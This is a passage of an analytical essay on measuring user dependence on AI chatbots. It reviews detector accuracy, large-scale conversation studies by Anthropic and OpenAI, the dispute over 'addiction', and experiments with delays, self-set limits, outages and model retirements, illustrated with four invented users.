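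Every configuration missed every case of two behaviours, compulsive return and needing other people less. There was only one example of compulsive return, so this doesn't show that models can't recognise it, but the human readers also agreed less about it than about any other behaviour. The chats may have been too short to show someone trying to stop and failing. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the median history covered about a tenth of a day.

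Nguyen and colleagues suggest that usage patterns over time and people's own reports may be better evidence of compulsive use. The log is therefore useful alongside the conversations. Owen's messages can show that he didn't want to come back the twelve times that the log recorded.

False alarms are a further problem, because the test contained one real case for every four other messages, and real conversations contain far fewer. Users deferred to the AI's judgment in only 87 of 12,726 messages. If a detector catches 93 per cent of real cases in the test and 93 per cent of its flags are right, it wrongly flags about 1.75 per cent of the other messages. At those rates, it would find 81 real cases among the 12,726 messages and raise about 221 false alarms, so only 27 per cent of its flags would be right. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers deliberately made half of the other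 messages in the test hard to tell apart from real cases. But they warn that the test scores don't show how precise a detector would be in practice.

A label has one practical advantage over a count because it can guide how the AI responds, whereas a timer can only be used to prompt a break. If someone keeps asking the AI to decide things for them, Nguyen and colleagues propose that it ask for the person's own view before giving advice. That would do little harm if the label were wrong.

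### A week of conversations with Claude

Anthropic has applied similar methods on a much larger scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Besides dependence, they studied whether a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, moral judgments that weren't really their own, or actions that went against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person's values are or what they did next.

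A small Claude model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, one of which was reliance and dependency:

| Level | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant is one tool among many, and the person manages normally without it |
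| Mild | The person checks it habitually or feels uncomfortable without it, but still manages |
| Moderate | The person has difficulty managing without it and is distressed when it is unavailable |
| Severe | The person can't get through the day without it and has little other support |

The levels depend mainly on how the person copes without the assistant, so Ruth could work with hers until midnight for a week and still belong in the first row. Sharma and colleagues also don't regard losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

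Severe cases were rare:

| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that someone had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

Severe reliance occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In a group of such conversations, people asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about running out of messages, and kept coming back after saying they would act on their own. Some dismissed therapy or their families as unhelpful. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people who seemed to have no working support from others, but most came from people who had some.

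About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which people had apparently come to believe something false. The share was below average when people had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. People expressed regret in many of these conversations, and one complained about a message Claude had drafted, saying "it wasn't me".

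A thumbs up, like a return visit, can show that someone liked a conversation, but not that it did them good. The ratings are also limited evidence because most people don't rate their conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about simple failures, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

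We should treat the percentages as rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human reader's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that answered "mild" every time would meet that standard for every conversation except the severe ones, which matter most here.

Owen could also go unnoticed because the researchers looked at each conversation in isolation to protect privacy. If he starts a new chat each time he worries about his heart, the model is given twelve separate, sensible health questions.

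### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI says it looks for patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

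OpenAI found these signs in 0.03 per cent of messages. If the 0.15 per cent of users who show them send at least as many messages on average as other users, no more than a fifth of their messages contain such signs. Someone reading a few of their messages at random could easily miss the problem.

OpenAI says its 0.15 per cent estimate is uncertain, because some of the cases it flags are false alarms and small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably when cases are so rare. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were dependent, so their agreement doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimate. OpenAI also estimates that undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users fell by about 80 per cent, but that is a change in the model's behaviour and doesn't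 show that fewer people were attached.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It didn't give a new figure for emotional reliance.

### What counts as the right answer

Nguyen et al. and Sharma et al. both checked their models against human readers. These checks show whether the models agree with the readers, but the readers might be wrong about the user, so an alternative is to ask the users.

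*Always Want to Use it for Everything* surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, and 74 agreed that they felt dependent on AI chatbots. Yet these 74 scored on the "disagree" side overall on existing scales of AI dependence. They typically gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether losing access to chatbots would be unbearable. They did score higher than the others on some questions, such as whether they relied on chatbots too much, but a cutoff at the midpoint of the scales would have missed a typical member of the group.

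How often people used chatbots matched their own sense of whether they were dependent much better. The typical person who felt dependent used one several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. Frequency correlated with felt dependence at 0.53, the highest of any question for which the researchers reported a significant difference. Session length did not differ significantly between the two groups.

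This is weaker support for counting visits than it seems. Participants included frequent use when they explained what they meant by dependence, so the two questions partly measured the same thing. They may also have judged themselves dependent because they noticed how often they opened the app. The result doesn't show that frequent visits are a sign of a problem that visitors would describe in terms other than frequency.

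Participants also described handing their learning and decisions over to chatbots, and feeling that their abilities were fading as a result. One felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn new things alone. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. A model used to detect emotional overreliance might therefore flag nothing in most of their transcripts, which could consist largely of requests for homework help and restaurant suggestions.

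Researchers don't agree on what they are measuring, either. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that the definitions often didn't match the questions asked. For example, one 2025 paper treats dependency on AI as a form of addiction, while another from the same year treats dependence as something milder that seldom becomes as serious. Almost all of the 37 studies relied on surveys, and more than half used students. A company might train a model to predict scores on one of these scales and still not know whether it had found people who can't stop using AI, people who are attached to it or people who delegate tasks to it, such as writing essays.

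### The argument over addiction

Some people describe their chatbot use as an addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use and found symptoms that matched those in research on other addictions. They distinguished three types of addiction, involving roleplay, attachment to a companion and endless searches for information. Because they looked for entries by people who reported a problem, they can show what the problem is like but not how common it is.

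Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming “AIholic”* that chatbot use shouldn't be labelled addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, loss of control, distress and difficulty functioning, which they say research hasn't provided. They worry that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

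A critical review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026, supports this caution. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports that the reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots. But they conclude that the studies show neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction, and they describe a wide range of involvement instead. The psychiatrist Octavian Vasiliu also does not treat problematic chatbot use as an established diagnosis. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), he cites preliminary evidence that emotional attachment and instant rewards may contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people.

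The sceptics seem right about the diagnosis, at least for now, but Owen's difficulty is still real. He may be anxious about his health in a way that would once have led him to consult a medical encyclopedia. If so, "chatbot addiction" would describe his trouble poorly and might lead to the wrong treatment. For internet use in general, *Are you on the internet or using screen based devices* recommends "problematic use" over "addiction", partly because the older term implies that people are addicted to a medium.

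How much a company needs to know beyond the transcript depends on the word it uses. If Owen writes that he has tried to stop and failed, the company can use a model to identify that statement. To call him addicted, it would also need to know how he is sleeping, whether he still goes to work and what happens when he puts the phone away.

### Fiction, silence and privacy

People also write things in chats that aren't true of themselves. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their 155 conversations by hand because they were entirely storytelling, in which "I can't live without you" may be a character's line. Even so, one of the 12 conversations in which they found harm centred on a fictional breakup. Similarly, Anthropic's model was meant to find people who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged people who made Claude call them "Master".

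What people leave out can mislead just as badly. Teresa might tell her assistant in March that she has nobody else to talk to, then join a choir in April and never mention it. Someone who regrets following Claude's advice may not come back to say so, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low.

Following the same person across many conversations would help with some of this. It might show that Owen keeps asking the same question, or that Teresa has started to mention new friends. But the company would have to keep a record of a person's fears and relationships over months, including details about relatives and partners who never agreed to it. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own machines to avoid sending donated chats to an outside company. They warn that a service could use signs of emotional reliance to increase engagement,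 and they recommend collecting as little as possible and giving users control. Owen might be willing to let his assistant count how often he asks about his heart if he could see the count and delete it.

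## Which tests could tell the four reasons apart?

Logs and transcripts record what people do while their circumstances stay the same, when Ruth, Owen, Teresa and Karim may visit equally often. A change in circumstances should make their visits differ. In the earlier sum, a person returns when value, impulse and switching cost together exceed the outside option. Each person's visits depend on a different term, so changing one term at a time should affect one person's visits more than the others'.

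### What each change should do

All four start with a surplus of 2. Here are five changes, with invented sizes:

- A short delay before the assistant opens halves impulse and costs everyone 0.5 in patience.
- The company offers a usage limit. People decide about it in advance, when no impulse is acting on them, so they compare value plus switching cost with the outside option.
- Moving to a rival becomes easy, so the switching cost falls to zero.
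- Human company becomes easier to find, which raises Teresa's outside option from 0 to 3. The others already have company.
- The answers get worse, which halves the assistant's value to everyone.

| Change | Ruth (trust) | Owen (compulsion) | Teresa (loneliness) | Karim (lock-in) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 1.5 | −0.5 (?) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Offered limit | 2 | −2 (?) | 2 (?) | 2 |
| Easy transfer | 2 (?) | 2 (?) | 2 | −2 |
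| More human company | 2 | 2 (?) | −1 | 2 |
| Worse answers | −0.5 (?) | 1.5 (?) | 1 (?) | 1.5 |

A number below zero means the person stops visiting or, in the row on limits, wants the limit. Only one person falls below zero in each row, and each person does so in at least one row. Real results would be messier, partly because most people have more than one reason for coming back.

The question marks show which predictions could easily be wrong. If Owen opens the assistant out of fear rather than absent-mindedness, he will still be afraid after a few seconds of waiting. He might refuse a limit because he dreads being without an answer. Teresa might accept one because she is embarrassed about how she spends her evenings. If transferring to a rival assistant were easy, Ruth might switch to one that is just as reliable and cheaper, and Owen might start asking both. If Owen had more company,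 he might ask his new friends about his chest.

Worse answers are the hardest change to interpret. Ruth may visit more at first because a bad answer needs a follow-up, and Owen may ask more until he gets relief. Teresa might not notice worse tax advice, but she would notice a colder manner.

### Six seconds of waiting

The clearest evidence on delays comes from social media. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes an experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17, who installed an app that recorded their social media use. After two weeks, the app began to interrupt them. One randomly chosen group had to wait six seconds every time they opened social media. Another had to enter how long they meant to stay, and got a reminder if they stayed longer. A third had to reflect on why they were there, but only every fifth time they opened it,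 and this prompt had little effect.

| | Waiting | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | down 59% | down 38% |
| Average session length | up 40% | up 27% |
| Total time | down 36% | down 31% |
| Cut in time, high and low addiction scores | no significant difference | 38% and 23% |
| Cut in time, low and high self-control | 32% and 39% | 36% and 25% |

A six-second wait prevented more than half of the visits, so many can't have mattered much to the person making them. But the wait did not work better on teenagers with high addiction scores, and it worked slightly worse on those with low self-control. This contradicts the prediction for Owen. A delay may mostly stop automatic visits, which Wadsley and Ihssen found to be common and unrelated to problematic use. Perhaps people with good self-control also use the pause to reconsider, while others just wait for it to end.

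The planning prompt did separate the groups. People answering it state an intention, which they can then compare with their behaviour. A company that wanted to know who was struggling would probably learn more by asking people how long they meant to stay than by making them wait.

Haliburton, Grüning and Riedel followed people who had chosen to use the same app, for an average of 13.4 weeks. These people made fewer attempts to open their target apps over time, and a larger share of their visits was intentional. They also took periodic breaks from the delays. Turning off a delay you chose for yourself may be more informative than the delay's effect, though some people will turn it off because they are on holiday.

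Chen and Gero (2026) put the obstacle inside the conversation instead. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, 24 people did short writing tasks with six awkward versions of a chatbot. One showed its answer for only 15 seconds at a time. Another made people draft their own answer before it replied. All six took longer than an ordinary chatbot, felt like more work, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. Chen and Gero had also tried longer waits but dropped them as too long for a brief exchange.

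They aimed to keep people involved in their work, not to reduce visits, so the study doesn't test the first row of the table. The version that asks for a draft might still suit Owen, who would have to write down the answer the hospital has already given him.

### Paying people to cut down and letting them limit themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report the most thorough test of limits. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with advertisements that didn't mention phone use and studied them from March to July 2020. All participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

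The researchers randomised two treatments independently. A quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Sixty per cent of participants got a feature for setting a daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit immediately.

The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others did for the first three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the next three. This persistence is evidence of habit, meaning that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow.

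Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out in *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief that looks back on the experiment, that a habit alone does not show compulsion. The limits test self-control more directly. Nobody got a reward for using them, yet 78 per cent of people who had the feature set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept them through the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. Like the smokers' torn-up dollar bills, these choices suggest a self-control problem.

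To estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues model habit as a stock that past use builds up:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

Here, ρ is the share that carries over, between 0 and 1. A larger stock makes further use more attractive. The model also includes temptation, which makes using an app more appealing in the moment but not when people plan ahead. Impulse is the equivalent term in the four-term sum.

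If the limits removed all temptation, then temptation directly added 22 minutes of use a day. But giving in today also adds to the stock, which increases use tomorrow. Including this effect raises the model's estimate of use due to self-control problems to 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. The assumption about the limits is cautious, because they probably removed only some of the temptation. Other assumptions, such as a straight-line demand curve, mainly make the model workable.

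The effect also varied widely around the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

Accepting a limit is a poor way to tell these people apart. According to the brief, 89 per cent of people with the feature used it, although about 42 per cent of participants had expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones. If both figures apply to the same group, at least 31 per cent of that group set a limit without having expressed a wish to change. The surveys walked everyone through setting limits, so some people may have just gone along with it. Paying for a limit or repeatedly breaking it should be better evidence, for the same reason that closing and reopening a Facebook account was.

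The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the apps were mostly social media. A daily time limit might also miss Owen's short visits, as a break timer would. He would need a limit on questions about his heart, which a company could enforce only by reading what he types.

### Breaks, abstinence and outages

A person's return after a break is ambiguous even in theory. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a user whose interest runs down with use and recovers during breaks. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with visits as the predator and interest as the prey. In the long run, their equations make the visit rate proportional to

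(1/k) × (1 − c/k)

where k is the share of visits at which the service does not suggest a break, and c is how fast the urge to visit fades compared with how strongly good content feeds it. Suppose c is 0.25. With no breaks, k is 1 and the rate is 0.75. If the service suggests a break at half of the visits, k is 0.5 and the rate is 1. The user now comes a third more often but consumes a third less, since half of the visits end in a break.

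A company that judged break reminders by return visits might therefore conclude that they had failed or that they were good for business. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated behaviour built from real data, so their results show what could happen but don't establish what ChatGPT's reminders do.

Actually giving up AI has had a less obvious effect on later use than the payments had on phone use. Zhao and colleagues followed up two weeks after the end of the trial that made ChatGPT users slightly less lonely. People who had given up AI for two weeks reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than people who had given it up for a day. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Either people overestimated how much they had changed, or there were too few records to show the change.

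A smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to work without AI models for four days and to write in a diary whenever they wanted to use one. Stopping frustrated them, and some put tasks off until the study ended. They compared the experience to being without a dishwasher, a car or Google. Two of them turned to other people and found them more helpful than the AI had been.

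Oh and colleagues interpret the discomfort as a sign that AI has become part of the infrastructure of work. That seems right for the dishwasher comparisons, though one participant also felt like a developer who "can't even catch a bug". The ten participants were chosen for their heavy reliance, so they can't show how common either feeling is, but they do show that being uncomfortable without something isn't the same as craving it.

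Outages are a natural version of this test because a server failure is unrelated to any one user's state of mind. Oh and colleagues mention a failure at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 that disrupted ChatGPT. A burst of visits afterwards would be hard to interpret, since Ruth would return with a backlog of tax questions and Owen with hours of worry. A company might learn more from failed attempts during the outage. Forty attempts in an hour could suggest compulsion, but a user with an urgent deadline might do the same.

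### When companies change the product

Companies also create unplanned tests when they change or close a service. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024), cited in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), examined people's experiences of losing the AI companion app Soulmate. After that shutdown, some users saved their records, some moved their companion to another platform or recreated it there, and some changed how they socialised, according to the summary in *After the lights go out* (Ling and Zou, 2026).

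What people try to save when they lose an assistant might indicate why they used it. Karim would want his glossaries, Teresa would want the same companion back, and Ruth would look for anything equally good at tax. Ling and Zou tested a version of this idea by following 114 accounts on the social network Weibo before and after the Chinese AI service Doubao ended its user-built agents in July 2026. Accounts that had written more about companionship or farewell later posted more about rebuilding their agent. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of posts about companionship or farewell, the odds that a later post was about rebuilding were about 1.5 times as high.

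But those accounts also posted more about finding a substitute service, which we would expect from people like Ruth if the idea were right. Only 16 posts after the closure were about substitutes, and the researchers counted reposts and news as well as personal accounts. So this is a reasonable way to guess somebody's motive, but not to establish it.

Replacing a model is a cleaner test of lock-in, because the user keeps the same account and files. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored GPT-4o after protests, and set its final shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. If someone's visits fell in August and recovered when GPT-4o returned, lock-in could not explain the change.

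Trust and attachment could both explain the protest over GPT-4o's replacement, because the model's manner and abilities changed together. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who cried all morning and another who complained that the new model struggled with reasoning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the protest was grief or a sober judgment that the product had got worse. A company could separate the two reasons by changing only the tone for some users and only the accuracy for others.

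The tools for moving to a rival offer another natural experiment. Google's import feature reached America in March 2026 but not Britain, so another company could check whether its users with long histories then began leaving faster in America than in Britain. But Americans were also cancelling ChatGPT that month over a defence contract. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare users with long and short histories within each country, since anger about the contract had little to do with how long a user's history was.

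There is less evidence on the effect of better access to human company. In the student trial described earlier, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, but talking to a chatbot did not. To test this with people like Teresa, researchers could make similar introductions for a randomly chosen group and then count visits to the assistant. If her visits fell, loneliness would be a good explanation for her earlier use. If they stayed the same, she might like the assistant for its own sake, or she might not have taken to the people she met.

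### Why grief does not show compulsion

People who lose an AI companion are often very upset. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates, the removal of erotic roleplay from Replika in February 2023 and ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that the effect for Replika lasted close to a month.

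Distress at separation from a chatbot does not prove dependence, though some researchers measure dependence partly this way. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a month-long ChatGPT trial whose emotional dependence scale asked about such distress. Someone who missed a good friend would also score high on a scale like this.

The four-term sum shows why the inference fails. If the assistant vanished, Ruth and Teresa would each lose 2. Owen would gain 2, because he would stop giving up an outside option worth 3 for visits worth 1. Yet all three might be miserable on the first evening, and Owen might be the most miserable. The difference would show only over the following weeks, as Owen began to feel better and Teresa went on missing something that had helped her. A study that measures distress in the first few days will therefore mostly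 record people's reaction to losing the assistant, whether or not it had helped them.

One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote that GPT-4o had "saved me from anxiety and depression". That may be true, or it may be how a dependent person describes what they depend on. De Freitas takes the first possibility seriously, saying that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" because it can give people a sense of security. Boles reports the study's main weakness, which is that people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably unusually keen users.

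*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of altered or lost AI companions. Users' distress resembled grief after a breakup, but according to the review, the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder. People also grieve when good relationships end, so distress at losing a companion does not by itself show that the reliance was unhealthy.

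### Asking people whether they are glad

The simplest test is to ask people later whether they are glad of the time they spent. Their answer depends a lot on when they are asked. Owen would say yes only in the ten minutes or so after each visit. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, asking about mood at the end of each session would have picked up the brief lift but not the growing distress at parting. It seems better to ask on an ordinary day, some weeks in, and again after a break.

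The wording of the question matters too. Allcott and colleagues asked people whether they had used their phones too much, too little or the right amount over the past three weeks, and how much they would ideally have changed their use. They also asked whether the phone made their lives better or worse. More than half said they used it too much, but only 19 per cent said it made their lives worse. People can overuse something and still be better off with it, so a company that asked only one of these questions would get a misleading answer.

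Another difficulty is that not everyone answers surveys. Of the 625 people in the ChatGPT abstinence trial, 442 answered the survey two weeks after it ended. Surveys inside an app miss everyone who has stopped using it. A company could write to former users as well, though people who left in disgust may not reply.

Dependence can also affect the answer, though the high value that troubled Facebook users placed on their time there may have been real. Somebody who has stopped seeing friends may sincerely call the assistant the best part of the day. Owen might also lie if he thought an honest answer would get him locked out.

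Another test is to ask people to predict their own use. Allcott and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts of their phone use, and those who were neither paid to cut their use nor given a way to limit it guessed about 4 per cent too low. The average gap is small, but an individual's could be large. If Owen expects to ask about his heart once this week and asks thirty times, the difference is informative even if he never admits to a problem. A gap can also have innocent causes, such as a tax inspection that Ruth didn't foresee.

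### A combination that might work

A workable test would start with a company inviting users to say, on a calm day, what they use the assistant for and whether they would like to use it less. The company could then offer everyone a planning prompt and a limit they set themselves, and record whether they kept the limit, broke it or switched it off. Some weeks later, it could ask the same questions again, including of people who had left. Among volunteers, it could also randomise who gets a delay, help with moving files or an introduction to a local group.

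The randomised changes would show how common each reason is among the volunteers. They would reveal less about any one person, because many things could reduce that person's visits in a given week. For individuals, the most useful evidence is probably a stated wish to stop combined with repeated failure to keep to a limit.

Even that leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose that 3.1 per cent of users are compulsive, the share with problematic use in the Facebook study. Suppose also that compulsive users are three times as likely as other users to want to stop, and five times as likely to break a limit repeatedly. These multiples are invented. If the two signs are independent, a user who shows both has a 32 per cent chance of being compulsive. The real figure might be lower, because people who want to stop are also more likely to set limits and break them. A 32 per cent chance would justify asking Owen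 whether he wants help, but not cutting him off.

Consent matters more here than in ordinary product testing, because some of the changes can hurt people. Giving Ruth worse tax answers to see whether she leaves would be indefensible, since the errors could harm her clients. A company can learn much the same thing by giving some users a better model before others get it. Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust works whether the model is made better or worse.

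Taking support away is even riskier. Among the Reddit posts that expressed loss of an attachment, about 20 per cent of those on Replika and 15 per cent of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "suicide". These terms are not diagnoses, but they are reason enough not to experiment by removing a companion without users' knowledge. The abstinence studies recruited people who had agreed to stop, and Oh and colleagues told their participants that they could quit at any time. Someone in Teresa's position should have other support in place before she agrees to anything similar.

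Companies will still retire models for ordinary reasons. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no major companion platform has deliberately designed an ending for its users. Doubao announced the end of its agents 11 days ahead and gave people extra time afterwards to save their conversations. That is better than no notice, but 11 days would not be long for Teresa to find somebody else to talk to in the evenings.
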